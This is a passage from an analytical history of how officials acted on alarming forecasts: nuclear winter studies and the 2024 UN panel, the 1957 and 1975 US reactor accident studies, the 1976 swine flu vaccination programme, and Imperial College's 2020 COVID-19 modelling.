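Small disagreements about the soot lead to large ones about the darkness. If the soot layer has an absorption depth $\tau$, a measure of how much soot lies between the sun and the ground, the share of sunlight that gets through is roughly

$$e^{-\tau}$$

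Soot with an optical depth of 2 lets through about 14 per cent of the light, and soot with an optical depth of 4 lets through about 2 per cent, so doubling the soot cuts the light reaching the ground to about a seventh.

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, usually called TTAPS after their initials, combined the physical steps in *Nuclear Winter* (1983). They simulated many wars, most with yields of several thousand megatons. In many of the simulations, smoke and dust circled the Earth within one or two weeks, average light fell to a few per cent of normal, and land temperatures dropped to between −15 and −25 °C. They called the results "necessarily imprecise" but thought serious effects were the most probable outcome.

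The group had developed its models to study volcanic eruptions. *Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983), an article for the general public, says the group's calculations agreed well with the cooling measured after eruptions. But that cooling was generally a fraction of a degree, and the group was now predicting a drop of tens of degrees from a different kind of particle.

### How Sagan presented the findings

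Sagan, probably the best-known scientist in America, told the public about nuclear winter before other scientists could read the paper. His article appeared in October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. The paper came out in *Science* on 23 December. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* recounts that a companion study dealt with the biological effects, and that the scientists would not rule out human extinction.

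According to the historian William Knoblauch (2014), Sagan then campaigned to publicize the findings. He worked with a public relations firm, prepared a tour of college campuses and warned tens of millions of viewers in a television discussion after *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack. He was also lucky with the timing. One promoter of the findings said in Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) that reporters had come back from the American invasion of Grenada with little to write about because the government had restricted coverage.

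In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) argued that the nuclear powers should cut their arsenals until no war could cause a climatic catastrophe, which meant keeping only a small percentage of their strategic weapons. *Reason* reports that he called for fewer than 1,000. At the time, the two superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads between them.

He also had a new argument against striking first. In the 1963 war games that Kennedy heard about, a first strike failed because too many Soviet weapons survived to hit back. If TTAPS was right, even a first strike that destroyed every Soviet weapon would fail, because the smoke would ruin the attacker's own harvests.

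The threshold is a weak point in Sagan's case, though. If a war below a certain size would not cause a nuclear winter, a planner can conclude that the country needs fewer weapons, or that it needs smaller, more accurate ones aimed away from cities. The second conclusion is close to what Schlesinger wanted in the 1970s, and it requires modernising the arsenal.

### What the two governments did

Congress gave Sagan little support, though Knoblauch names one sympathetic senator, William Proxmire of Wisconsin. But Congress required the Pentagon to report on the subject, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger sent his report in March 1985. Weinberger accepted that nuclear war might affect the climate, stressed how uncertain the estimates were, and saw no reason to change strategy. The historian Lawrence Badash, whose work Knoblauch summarises, argued in 2001 that the Reagan administration had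 co-opted nuclear winter to promote deterrence and even the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield.

The administration's reasoning made some sense. If nuclear war would be even worse than people had thought, preventing it mattered more, and Weinberger believed that deterrence and missile defence prevented it. But he had believed that already, so he could accept the finding without changing his position. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee had similarly presented each of its death tolls as a reason for the programmes the services wanted.

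Officials could not easily have dismissed the science as the work of activists, because an internal US study of the global physical effects of a nuclear exchange reached findings close to those of TTAPS. The study, released only recently, is described in a National Security Archive text that the blogger ohomen171 (2024) reposted. It found that smoke could cut the light reaching the ground in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 per cent or more and cool the continents by up to 30 °C.

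Reagan seems to have taken nuclear winter seriously. In February 1985 he told the *New York Times* that, according to many reputable scientists, nobody would win a nuclear war "because we would wipe out the Earth as we know it". He then asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do if a single volcano could bring snow in July. Because he said this at the time, it is good evidence of what he thought, but it does little to show that nuclear winter changed his mind. He had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and he announced the missile shield in March 1983, seven months before Sagan's article.

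The evidence on Mikhail Gorbachev is mostly retrospective. In 2000 he told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. Frank von Hippel, one of the physicists who had challenged Schlesinger's casualty figures, says in the Retro Report film that Gorbachev has said the findings affected his thinking. Gorbachev had no obvious reason to invent this, but his recollections are open to the same doubt as McNamara's. His country was also running out of money, and a statesman might well prefer to remember acting on science and conscience.

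In December 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty that eliminated their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. It left tens of thousands of warheads in place, far more than Sagan's limit. Neither government adopted a ceiling based on a climate threshold, then or later. Lethal Heating's *The Atomic Origins of Climate Science* (2017) reports that the combined stockpile fell from more than 60,000 warheads in 1985 to fewer than 15,000. Most of that reduction came after the Cold War had ended, for reasons that had little to do with nuclear winter.

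Historians disagree about how much the findings mattered. Badash concluded in his 2009 book that nuclear winter was plausible but did little to shape policy. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, replies that it influenced the American debate over nuclear weapons and resonated in the Soviet Union. These claims are compatible, since an idea can influence debate without changing government policy.

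Rubinson reports that Soviet authorities welcomed the use of nuclear winter against American policy but kept the danger from their own public. The dissident Vladimir Brodsky and his Moscow Trust Group held demonstrations to publicise it, and the state tried him for "aggravated hooliganism". Rubinson argues that nuclear winter became a symbol of free speech and so a challenge to the whole Soviet system. He is more cautious about its influence on Gorbachev. According to Knoblauch's summary of the article, some Soviet leaders listened, and the theory may have given Gorbachev one more reason to cut military commitments he could not afford.

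### Milder estimates and damaged reputations

Researchers using better, three-dimensional models soon found less cooling than TTAPS had estimated. TTAPS had assumed average sunlight for the year and treated land and ocean separately, while the new models included the heat stored in the oceans, some of which winds carry over land. In the mid-1980s two of these researchers, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the apocalyptic version of the theory was now very improbable, though they still expected serious damage to the climate and food supplies.

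Accounts differ on how far the original theorists retreated. In January 1990 the *New York Times* reported in a headline that they were pulling back. But *Climate and Smoke*, which Turco, Toon and colleagues published the same month, presented its new estimates as broadly confirming the old ones. It restated the 1983 result as an average cooling over land of 10 to 25 °C, with 30 to 35 °C in the interiors of continents. Its new estimate for a full-scale war was 10 to 20 °C in midsummer over northern mid-latitude land. The two estimates cover different seasons and areas, so they don't give a clean measure of the change, but even a 10 °C drop in July would destroy most harvests.

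The scientists lost some credibility over the episode. George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory". The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the subject was "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". (Both quotations appear in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) on WattsUpWithThat, a hostile blog, so they may have been chosen for their harshness.) Rubinson found that two of Sagan's biographers had treated the campaign as an embarrassing misadventure. Sagan lost more credibility in 1991, when he predicted that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt South Asia's climate and it did not.

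Sagan's presentation of the findings seems to have done at least as much damage as the later revisions. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, was wary of Sagan's publicity early on, and Knoblauch notes that Sagan's obvious dislike of the arms race exposed him to attack. Because Sagan published in *Parade* first and demanded deep cuts in nuclear weapons, it was easy to treat any correction as a political defeat. Scientific bodies took the revisions more calmly. In *Nuclear Winter*, a letter to *The Scientist*, Malone points out that an international assessment still described the climatic effects as potentially more consequential worldwide than the direct ones, and that the United Nations accepted its own study without dissent in 1988.

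Officials remembered the retreat from the nuclear winter findings better than their reaffirmation. An essay reproduced by Energy Skeptic says that many military and political leaders dismiss nuclear winter as a hypothesis debunked in the late 1980s, and that it has had "very little—if any—impact" on American nuclear strategy. Interest also faded because the Cold War ended. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) describes a fierce debate that lasted for the rest of the 1980s and then largely died down, along with the research.

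### The modelling dispute since 2007

Toon, Turco and others reopened the question in 2007 by asking what a much smaller war, between India and Pakistan, would do. They concluded that far fewer weapons than people had supposed could disturb the climate. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues extended the calculation to crops, fisheries and livestock, and estimated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people. According to University of Cambridge (2023), the smallest war they considered would use about 0.1 per cent of the two countries' combined explosive power and still cause 225 million deaths.

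Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, disagreed in 2018. They modelled how the fires in an India–Pakistan war would burn and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cause a global winter. Critics objected that the simulated area held too little fuel to represent a dense city. The nuclear winter theory then gained some support when scientists tracked smoke from the 2017 Canadian wildfires rising to 23 kilometres and staying in the stratosphere for more than eight months. This showed that sunlight can lift soot once it is high up, which is the third step in the theory, but it didn't settle how much soot a burning city would send there.

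Congress ordered an independent assessment, which the National Academies published on 25 June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The agency that maintains American nuclear warheads paid for it. The National Academies committee examined four scenarios, from a single explosion to a large exchange, and traced the effects of each from fuel and fire through smoke and climate to ecosystems and society. It left out radioactive fallout. It found major uncertainties and missing data at every stage, and recommended that government agencies organise comparisons between models. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

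This is sensible advice for scientists, but it doesn't tell an official much about what to do in the meantime. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as still divided. Even so, an official has reason to take nuclear winter into account before they agree. If a large war had only a one in ten chance of starving five billion people, the expected deaths from famine would be 500 million, at least comparable with the hundreds of millions who might die in the explosions. In CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement for a lecture in October 2026, Toon also puts deaths from explosions in the hundreds of millions. He says that environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, but that those deaths are much harder to predict.

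### The UN panel and the states that opposed it

Ireland and New Zealand wanted an assessment that did not depend on a nuclear power. In 2024 they proposed that the UN appoint 21 experts to study the physical and social effects of nuclear war, including the fallout that the American committee had left out. The UN's First Committee approved the proposal on 1 November by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions (United Nations, *In 79 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 24 Drafts*). The full assembly adopted it on 24 December by 136 to 3, with 29 abstentions (UN General Assembly, voting record for *Nuclear war effects and scientific research*, 2024).

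Britain, France and Russia voted against it both times. China was the only nuclear-armed state in favour. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained. The United States abstained in committee and did not vote in the assembly.

The British ambassador David Riley argued against the panel in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*. He said that governments had recognised those consequences since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, that a panel could not produce "new" evidence, that its objectives were ill-defined, and that money was short. Diaz-Maurin (2024), in *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war*, reported that Britain, France and Russia gave no official reasons for their positions. Since he missed Britain's reasons, he may have missed reasons from France and Russia too.

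Riley's claim that there is nothing left to learn is hard to accept, because the National Academies found large gaps in knowledge a few months later and scientists disagree about whether a regional war would kill millions of people or more than a billion. His objection to the cost would have justified an abstention just as well. *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024), by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that had worked for the resolution, mentions reports that Britain and France lobbied other NATO members to vote no. They would have had little reason to do so if they expected the study to change nothing. The group concludes that the opponents know how destructive their weapons are and want to keep the public from finding out.

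A less sinister explanation is that a government that relies on nuclear deterrence could see the panel as part of a campaign against its policy. The idea for the panel came from scientific advisers to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Alan Robock, a climatologist who has worked on nuclear winter since the 1980s, told Diaz-Maurin that the panel's report would speed up adoption of that treaty. Under either explanation, both opponents and supporters of the panel seem to expect the study to strengthen demands for arms restraint.

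Christopher Yeaw, who works at a research institute sponsored by US Strategic Command, gave the clearest statement of this worry in May 2023, before the UN proposal existed. He told the National Academies committee that the United States should not let Russia and China think that concern about the environment had left it "self-deterred", because that belief would weaken deterrence. Robock took this to mean that officials had an interest in pretending the effects were smaller. Yeaw was making a narrower point about what adversaries would believe, but an official who accepts it has a reason to play down a finding even if he thinks it is true.

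China's vote may be a poor guide to what it expects the panel to find. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, told Diaz-Maurin that by voting yes, China had presented itself as more responsible than the other nuclear powers, which might ease the pressure to explain why it was expanding its arsenal.

The Secretary-General appointed the panel's members in 2025. The Japan Times reports that the members set up seven working groups and planned to meet every three months. Masao Tomonaga, a deputy chair and a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters that the panel hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". The panel is supposed to investigate whether that is true, so announcing it in advance gives doubters an easy reason to dismiss the report, much as Sagan's campaign did.

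In April 2026 the panel held a consultation in New York with governments, scientists and campaigners. According to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026), participants discussed how the findings could support risk reduction and disarmament talks. The UN scheduled two further sessions in Geneva for September. Outside groups have also held meetings, including a workshop in Stockholm in June. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), published that November, contains the workshop's papers. The panel's report is due in 2027, so its effect on policy is still unknown.

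### Does learning about nuclear winter weaken support for retaliation?

Paul Ingram, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, tested something close to what Yeaw feared, but on the public rather than on adversaries. *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) describes an online experiment in January 2023 with 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States. Half the participants in each country answered questions about nuclear winter and then looked for one minute at two infographics based on the 2022 famine study, while the other half did not see the infographics.

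All participants then read invented news reports set in July 2023. In the reports, Ukraine had fired 40 missiles deep into Russia, and Russia had responded by exploding three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. Each weapon was about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Participants rated five possible responses, from a ceasefire ultimatum to a nuclear strike on Russia. The table gives the share who supported the nuclear strike.

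| Group | Without infographics | With infographics | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All British participants | 20.8% | 18.1% | 2.7 |
| All American participants | 21.0% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| British Conservative voters | 33.3% | 22.3% | 11.0 |
| American Democratic voters | 24.6% | 15.8% | 8.8 |

Ingram reports the national results as relative falls of 13 per cent in Britain and 16 per cent in the United States, which sounds larger than three people in a hundred changing their answer. He also writes that all the statistics in his main findings are significant at the 95 per cent level. An ordinary two-sided test on his published counts doesn't bear this out for either country alone. If the infographics had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as big about 8 per cent of the time in the American sample and 15 per cent in the British one. Combining the two countries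 gives a firmer result:

$$z = \frac{0.210 - 0.177}{\sqrt{0.194 \times 0.806 \times \frac{2}{1500}}} \approx 2.3$$

Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2 per cent of the time, so the infographics probably reduced support for retaliation, by between half a point and six points.

The party results are more striking but less secure. Ingram looked separately at voters for the parties then in government, and he doesn't say whether he chose these groups before seeing the data. His counts imply that among Americans who were not Democratic voters, support for a nuclear strike was about 17 per cent without the infographics and nearly 20 per cent with them. That rise could easily be chance, but it means that the whole American fall in support came from Democratic voters. The difference between political groups is consistent with Kahan and colleagues' work.

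It is also unclear what the participants were reacting to. One of the infographics gave deaths from the explosions as well as from famine, and only the informed group had answered questions about how many people a nuclear war would kill. Ingram asked everyone whether the risk of global famine had influenced their choice, but he did not publish the answers, which would have helped to show whether famine was the reason. The report had not been peer-reviewed, according to ScienceAlert.

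Even so, a frightening account of nuclear winter's severity made people slightly less willing to support the most drastic response, whereas the usual worry is that frightened people demand too much. The infographics had an advantage over most alarming studies, because the proposed response could cause the disaster they described. Ingram measured opinions only minutes after people had seen the infographics. He asked about retaliation after a nuclear attack, but not about striking first or the size of arsenals, which Sagan had wanted governments to change.

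## What did reactor accident studies and epidemic forecasts lead governments to do?

Reactor accidents and epidemics happen, sometimes within months of a forecast, whereas no large war has tested the forecasts of nuclear winter. Officials have also had to decide by a fixed date whether to insure a plant, order vaccine or close schools, so it is easier to compare what analysts told them with what they did.

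### A worst case without a probability

In the mid-1950s, American power companies hesitated to build reactors because private insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a major accident. Congress was considering a law to deal with this, and its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked how bad such an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory made the estimate, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published the study in 1957 as WASH-740.

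In the worst case, an imagined reactor 30 miles upwind of a major city suddenly lost its coolant. The emergency cooling then failed, and so did the containment, the structure meant to keep radioactive material in. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, such an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Nuclear Monitor (2007), a newsletter critical of nuclear power, adds that radioactivity could contaminate up to 150,000 square miles, nearly the area of California.

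The Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* calls a catastrophic accident "extremely unlikely" in its abstract. That judgment was based on a poll of experts, and the study gave no calculated probability. Engineers at General Electric had tried to calculate the odds for the reactors at Hanford, but they had too little operating experience and computing power.

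Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. Private insurers then offered $60 million of coverage per accident. The government promised another $500 million, and the law capped liability at the total, about 8 per cent of the property damage in the worst case. A frightening study therefore accompanied a law that helped the industry grow. The bill was already pending when Congress asked for the study, so the study didn't cause the law, but it did show why private insurers would not take on the whole risk.

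Whether this response was proportionate depends on the missing probability. "Extremely unlikely" could mean a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor, or 1 in a million. With 100 reactors in operation, the first would mean a catastrophe about once a century and the second about once in 10,000 years. The best argument for the cap is that a major accident would have bankrupted any power company long before it paid out $7 billion, so victims were better off with a guaranteed $560 million. Critics could answer that sparing the owners most of the cost of a disaster gave them less reason to prevent one. The cap was easy to defend if the chance was 1 in a million, but at 1 in 10,000 it would have needed much stricter safety rules alongside it.

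The public seems to have noticed the deaths more than the word "unlikely". Time magazine later judged that the example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument, including those of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. This was an impression rather than a survey finding, but it is what probability neglect would predict.

By the mid-1960s the industry was planning much larger reactors. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, a 1965 update of the study raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths, about 13 times the earlier figure. The commission kept the update from the public. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* says the commission released its accident report only after somebody leaked it to the group in 1973. The group appears to mean the 1957 study, but Time reports that the commission released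 that study in 1957, so the leaked document was probably the update.

The commission's reasons for withholding the update are a matter of inference. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, which took over reactor regulation in 1975, says that its predecessor wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, but that engineers lacked the data and methods to prove it until the late 1960s. Publishing the update would have meant announcing a far higher death toll without being able to show how unlikely such an accident was. An honest official might reasonably have worried that people would misread the number. But the commission also had an industry to promote, and keeping the figure secret made later reassurances harder to believe.

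### How the Reactor Safety Study calculated the odds

In August 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that it had begun a new study, again to inform a decision about the liability law. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer, led the study. Its report, the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), came out in draft in 1974 and in final form in October 1975.

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to the valve faults, power failures and human errors that could have caused it. The team used the fault trees to work out the odds for each branch of the event tree, then estimated how much radioactivity would escape along each path and how many people it would harm.

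Failures with a shared cause can make these odds badly wrong. If two emergency pumps each fail one time in 100, independently of each other, both fail together one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of all failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a fire or the same mistake by a maintenance crew, the chance of losing both is about

$$0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 \approx 0.0011$$

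This is 11 times the figure for independent failures.

The estimates for the worst accident were no less severe than before. The table's figures for the first two studies come from the Environment & Society Portal. Those for the third come from *Rasmussen and the CANDU Reactor*, by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, which campaigns against nuclear power.

| Worst case | 1957 study | 1965 update | 1975 study |
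|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3,400 | 45,000 | 3,300 soon after the accident, plus 45,000 from cancer over 50 years |
| Injuries or radiation sickness | 43,000 | 100,000 | 45,000 |
| Property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion | $14 billion |

Rasmussen's team could reassure people only because it had calculated how rare such accidents would be. When the NRC published the study, it said in a press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities, and that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident. The NRC's chairman called the study "a soundly based and impressive work".

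The charts comparing reactor accidents with other dangers counted only people who would die soon after an accident. A footnote in the text published by the NRC says this was because the analysts lacked comparable data on the later effects of non-nuclear accidents, which is a fair reason to compare only early deaths. But in the worst case more than 90 per cent of the deaths would come later, from cancer, and a reader who skipped the footnote would not have known that the charts left these deaths out.

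### What the regulator took back

Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, particularly its executive summary. In July 1977 the commission appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group was hard to dismiss as partisan because its members included both Frank von Hippel, who had challenged the Pentagon's casualty figures two years earlier, and a researcher from the power industry's institute. It reported in September 1978.

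The following January, the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement that listed the main criticisms. The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed that the margins of error were "greatly understated", partly because the analysts could not quantify failures with a common cause. It also said that Rasmussen's staff had evaded some sound objections from reviewers, and that the executive summary did not convey how bad accidents could be or how uncertain the odds were. Lewis told the commission that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that it should not have been attached to the report.

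The group also called the study a substantial advance and said that the fault-tree and event-tree approach, given good data, was the best available tool for quantifying accident probabilities. It objected to the claim that anyone could use the method to calculate the overall risk precisely enough to reassure the public.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment where the data were adequate. Staff could use the study to compare designs or rank accident paths, but could not make its probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision.

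Few people noticed the distinction. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, televised a few days later, said that opponents of nuclear power had gained a psychological boost from the government's admission that some of its reassurance was unfounded. The Carter administration was then trying to speed up approval of new plants. Agency staff also heard a harsher message than the text contained. In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), Tom Murley, later a senior official at the agency, recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

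Ten weeks after the statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant through a small leak, its operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Its ranking of dangers was useful even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable, because an error that made every path to a meltdown look ten times safer would not change their order.

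The NRC had good grounds for its decision in January, and its statement was proportionate to the Lewis group's findings. The commission's earlier mistake, presenting the study in 1975 as proof that reactors were safe, did more harm. It encouraged everybody to argue about the total, while the warning about small leaks got less attention than it deserved. The summary could easily have included the cancer deaths and the margins of error, even if, as a defender might say, the public needed some comparison with familiar dangers and the full report ran to many volumes.

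The commissions that investigated Three Mile Island called for more risk assessment, and the method gradually came back into use. The NRC now describes it as one of its most powerful tools. Engineers also use it to judge faults they discover. If an emergency pump has been broken for some time, they can calculate how much that raised the chance of a meltdown. This use is narrower than reassuring the public, and engineers can check much of the analysis against operating records.

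### How a possibility reached President Ford

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, came down with respiratory infections. One recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight march and died. Laboratories traced his illness and a few others to a swine flu virus related to the one experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. Further tests found 13 sick men and perhaps 500 infections, all at Fort Dix. Nobody found the virus spreading between people anywhere else.

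Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed what followed from official files and interviews, at the request of the next administration's health secretary. On 10 March, the expert committee that advised the Center for Disease Control (CDC) agreed that a pandemic was possible. One influenza specialist, Edwin Kilbourne, thought it very likely, and had just argued in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every 11 years. Most members privately thought the chance was somewhere between 2 and 20 per cent, but none of them said so in the meeting. The wording changed as the news travelled upwards:

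| Date | Who was speaking | How they described the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most committee members, to themselves | A 2 to 20 per cent chance of a pandemic |
| 13 March | David Sencer, head of the CDC, in a memorandum | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 March | James Dickson, a health official, to the health secretary | Probability "unknown" |
| 15 March | David Mathews, the health secretary, to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
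| 24 March | President Gerald Ford, to the public | "A very real possibility" of an epidemic |

The experts gave their private odds in interviews a year or more later, when they knew that no pandemic had come, so they may have remembered being more doubtful than they had been. But the memoranda were written at the time, and they show the exaggeration clearly enough.

Mathews had merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a 2 per cent chance of spread and a 2 per cent chance of such severity combine to a chance of only 1 in 2,500. Few members of the committee expected anything like 1918, partly because doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many of the victims. But none could prove that the virus would be mild, and several senior officials had grown up with family stories about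 1918.

The experts withheld their numbers because they thought it unscientific to put a figure on a personal judgment, and worse to do so in front of laymen. Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of having refused. Kaplan and Garrick's account of probability as a degree of belief would have allowed the experts to give a figure. Officials who heard "unknown" took it to mean that the risk was serious.

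A probability estimate might not have changed Ford's decision. Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that no politician could face voters after a pandemic and explain that he had done nothing because the chance was only 2 or 5 per cent. Sencer's memorandum also put pressure on the White House. One participant called it "a gun to our head" because it would leak if Ford rejected it.

Ford did look for disagreement when he met a group of prominent scientists on 24 March. He asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He then asked for objections and, after a long silence, offered to see any doubter alone, but nobody came. Some of those present assumed he had already decided, and one later regretted keeping quiet. Russell Alexander, the committee member who had pressed hardest for caution, was not invited. Ford then announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole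 population.

### Was the swine flu programme an overreaction?

The programme is usually remembered as a fiasco, and Hansen and Tickner counted it among their four genuine false alarms. It looks better on the evidence of March 1976. Suppose that a pandemic had a 10 per cent chance of coming, would have killed 50,000 Americans, and would have killed half as many if the government had vaccinated people first. (These figures are invented, but they describe a much milder disease than that of 1918.) The preventable loss would have been

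$$0.10 \times 50{,}000 \times 0.5 = 2{,}500 \text{ deaths}$$

The programme would have cost $135 million, or $54,000 for each death it was expected to prevent. Even with only a 2 per cent chance of an epidemic, the cost would have been $270,000 per death prevented. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs, which they had to order within about two weeks, so waiting for certainty would have meant having no vaccine in the autumn.

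The deadline applied only to making the vaccine, so Ford could have ordered it in March and decided months later whether to inject anyone. Alexander had asked the committee at what point it would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and store the doses instead, but it never answered. Storing them would have spared healthy people an unnecessary injection and kept the government from defending a programme against a disease that nobody had, though it would not have saved much money, since the vaccine accounted for about $100 million of the budget.

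Sencer's staff had a serious objection to waiting, because the vaccine took two weeks to produce immunity, while the flu made people ill within days and could cross the country by air. If the government waited for the first outbreak, many people would catch the disease before their injections worked. One official imagined the public learning after a pandemic that the government had made a vaccine and then "put it in the refrigerator". But nobody seriously investigated how quickly the country could vaccinate in an emergency. Vice-President Nelson Rockefeller suggested asking the armed forces whether they could do it in two to four weeks, but his suggestion was not followed up.

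By the end of July, no new case had appeared anywhere for six months, and the programme had stalled because insurers refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers. Then an unknown lung disease killed several people who had attended a veterans' convention in Pennsylvania. For four days officials thought it might be swine flu. Laboratories ruled that out on 5 August, but within a week Congress passed a law that made the government, instead of the manufacturers, the defendant in injury claims. As with reactors in 1957, the government took over a liability that private insurers would not accept.

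Vaccination against swine flu began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people received injections in 11 weeks. The only case of swine flu in that time was in Missouri, and doctors could not trace it directly to pigs. In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, and more reports followed. The programme stopped on 16 December. Researchers later estimated that vaccination had raised the risk of the syndrome about elevenfold, to 1 in 105,000, with a 1 in 2 million risk of death. Across 40 million people, that comes to about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

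Buying the vaccine was a reasonable precaution, and "fiasco" is too strong a word for it. Starting the injections in October is much harder to defend, because officials had not changed the plan when the evidence changed. The lack of a stated probability mattered most at this point. An official who puts the chance at 10 per cent in March can revise it after six months without a case. Ford had only the word "possible", which was just as true in October. Neustadt and Fineberg therefore recommend that a health secretary whose experts refuse to give numbers should ask them what evidence would make them change course, and what they would then do.

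Some of the experts also reasoned in a way that made vaccination look right under almost any evidence. Reuel Stallones, a member of the committee, described four possible outcomes, depending on whether a pandemic came and whether the government had a vaccination programme. He saw avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. But the country ended up with a programme and no pandemic, and the programme led to side effects, financial costs and damage to the government's reputation.

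### Report 9 and the British lockdown

When Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published its ninth report on the new coronavirus on 16 March 2020, the world had recorded 164,837 cases and 6,470 deaths. A pandemic had already begun, so nobody needed to estimate its probability. The remaining questions were how bad it would get and what would slow it.

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, adapted a simulation that they had built for flu. It placed imaginary people in households, schools and workplaces and let the virus pass between them. Each infected person infected 2.4 others at the start, and about 0.9 per cent of infections were fatal. If nobody did anything to stop it, 81 per cent of the population would catch the virus and about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain.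 A rough check with a population of 66 million gives nearly the same answer:

$$66{,}000{,}000 \times 0.81 \times 0.009 \approx 480{,}000$$

Newspapers seized on the figure of half a million deaths. Ferguson and colleagues had called the scenario behind it "unlikely", since people would change their behaviour even without orders. Their case for drastic action depended on a second scenario, in which the government isolated the sick, quarantined their households and kept older people apart from others. They called this policy mitigation. It might halve deaths to about 250,000, but at the peak patients would still need eight times as many intensive care beds as hospitals could provide.

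The alternative was suppression, which meant cutting contacts across the whole population until infections fell. Ferguson and colleagues preferred it for countries that could manage it, but warned that it might have to continue, at least on and off, for 18 months or more until a vaccine arrived. They said they had not considered the ethical or economic implications of either strategy, although the costs of suppression would be enormous.

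The report probably did not frighten ministers into the lockdown, although the government announced advisory restrictions on the day it appeared and a compulsory lockdown a week later. According to Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists*, a committee of modellers had already warned of more than 500,000 deaths in a report of 2 March. Ministers did not order a lockdown then, and two weeks passed before they announced even the advisory restrictions, which suggests that a high death estimate was not enough to produce drastic action.

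Ferguson thought that the message was not getting through. In a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), its lead lawyer said that Ferguson had emailed a paper on when to introduce restrictions to an adviser in the Prime Minister's office on 10 March. Ferguson was extremely keen for the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, to see it. He told the inquiry that he would not have sent the email if he had been satisfied that the official scientific advisory group was passing on his views properly.

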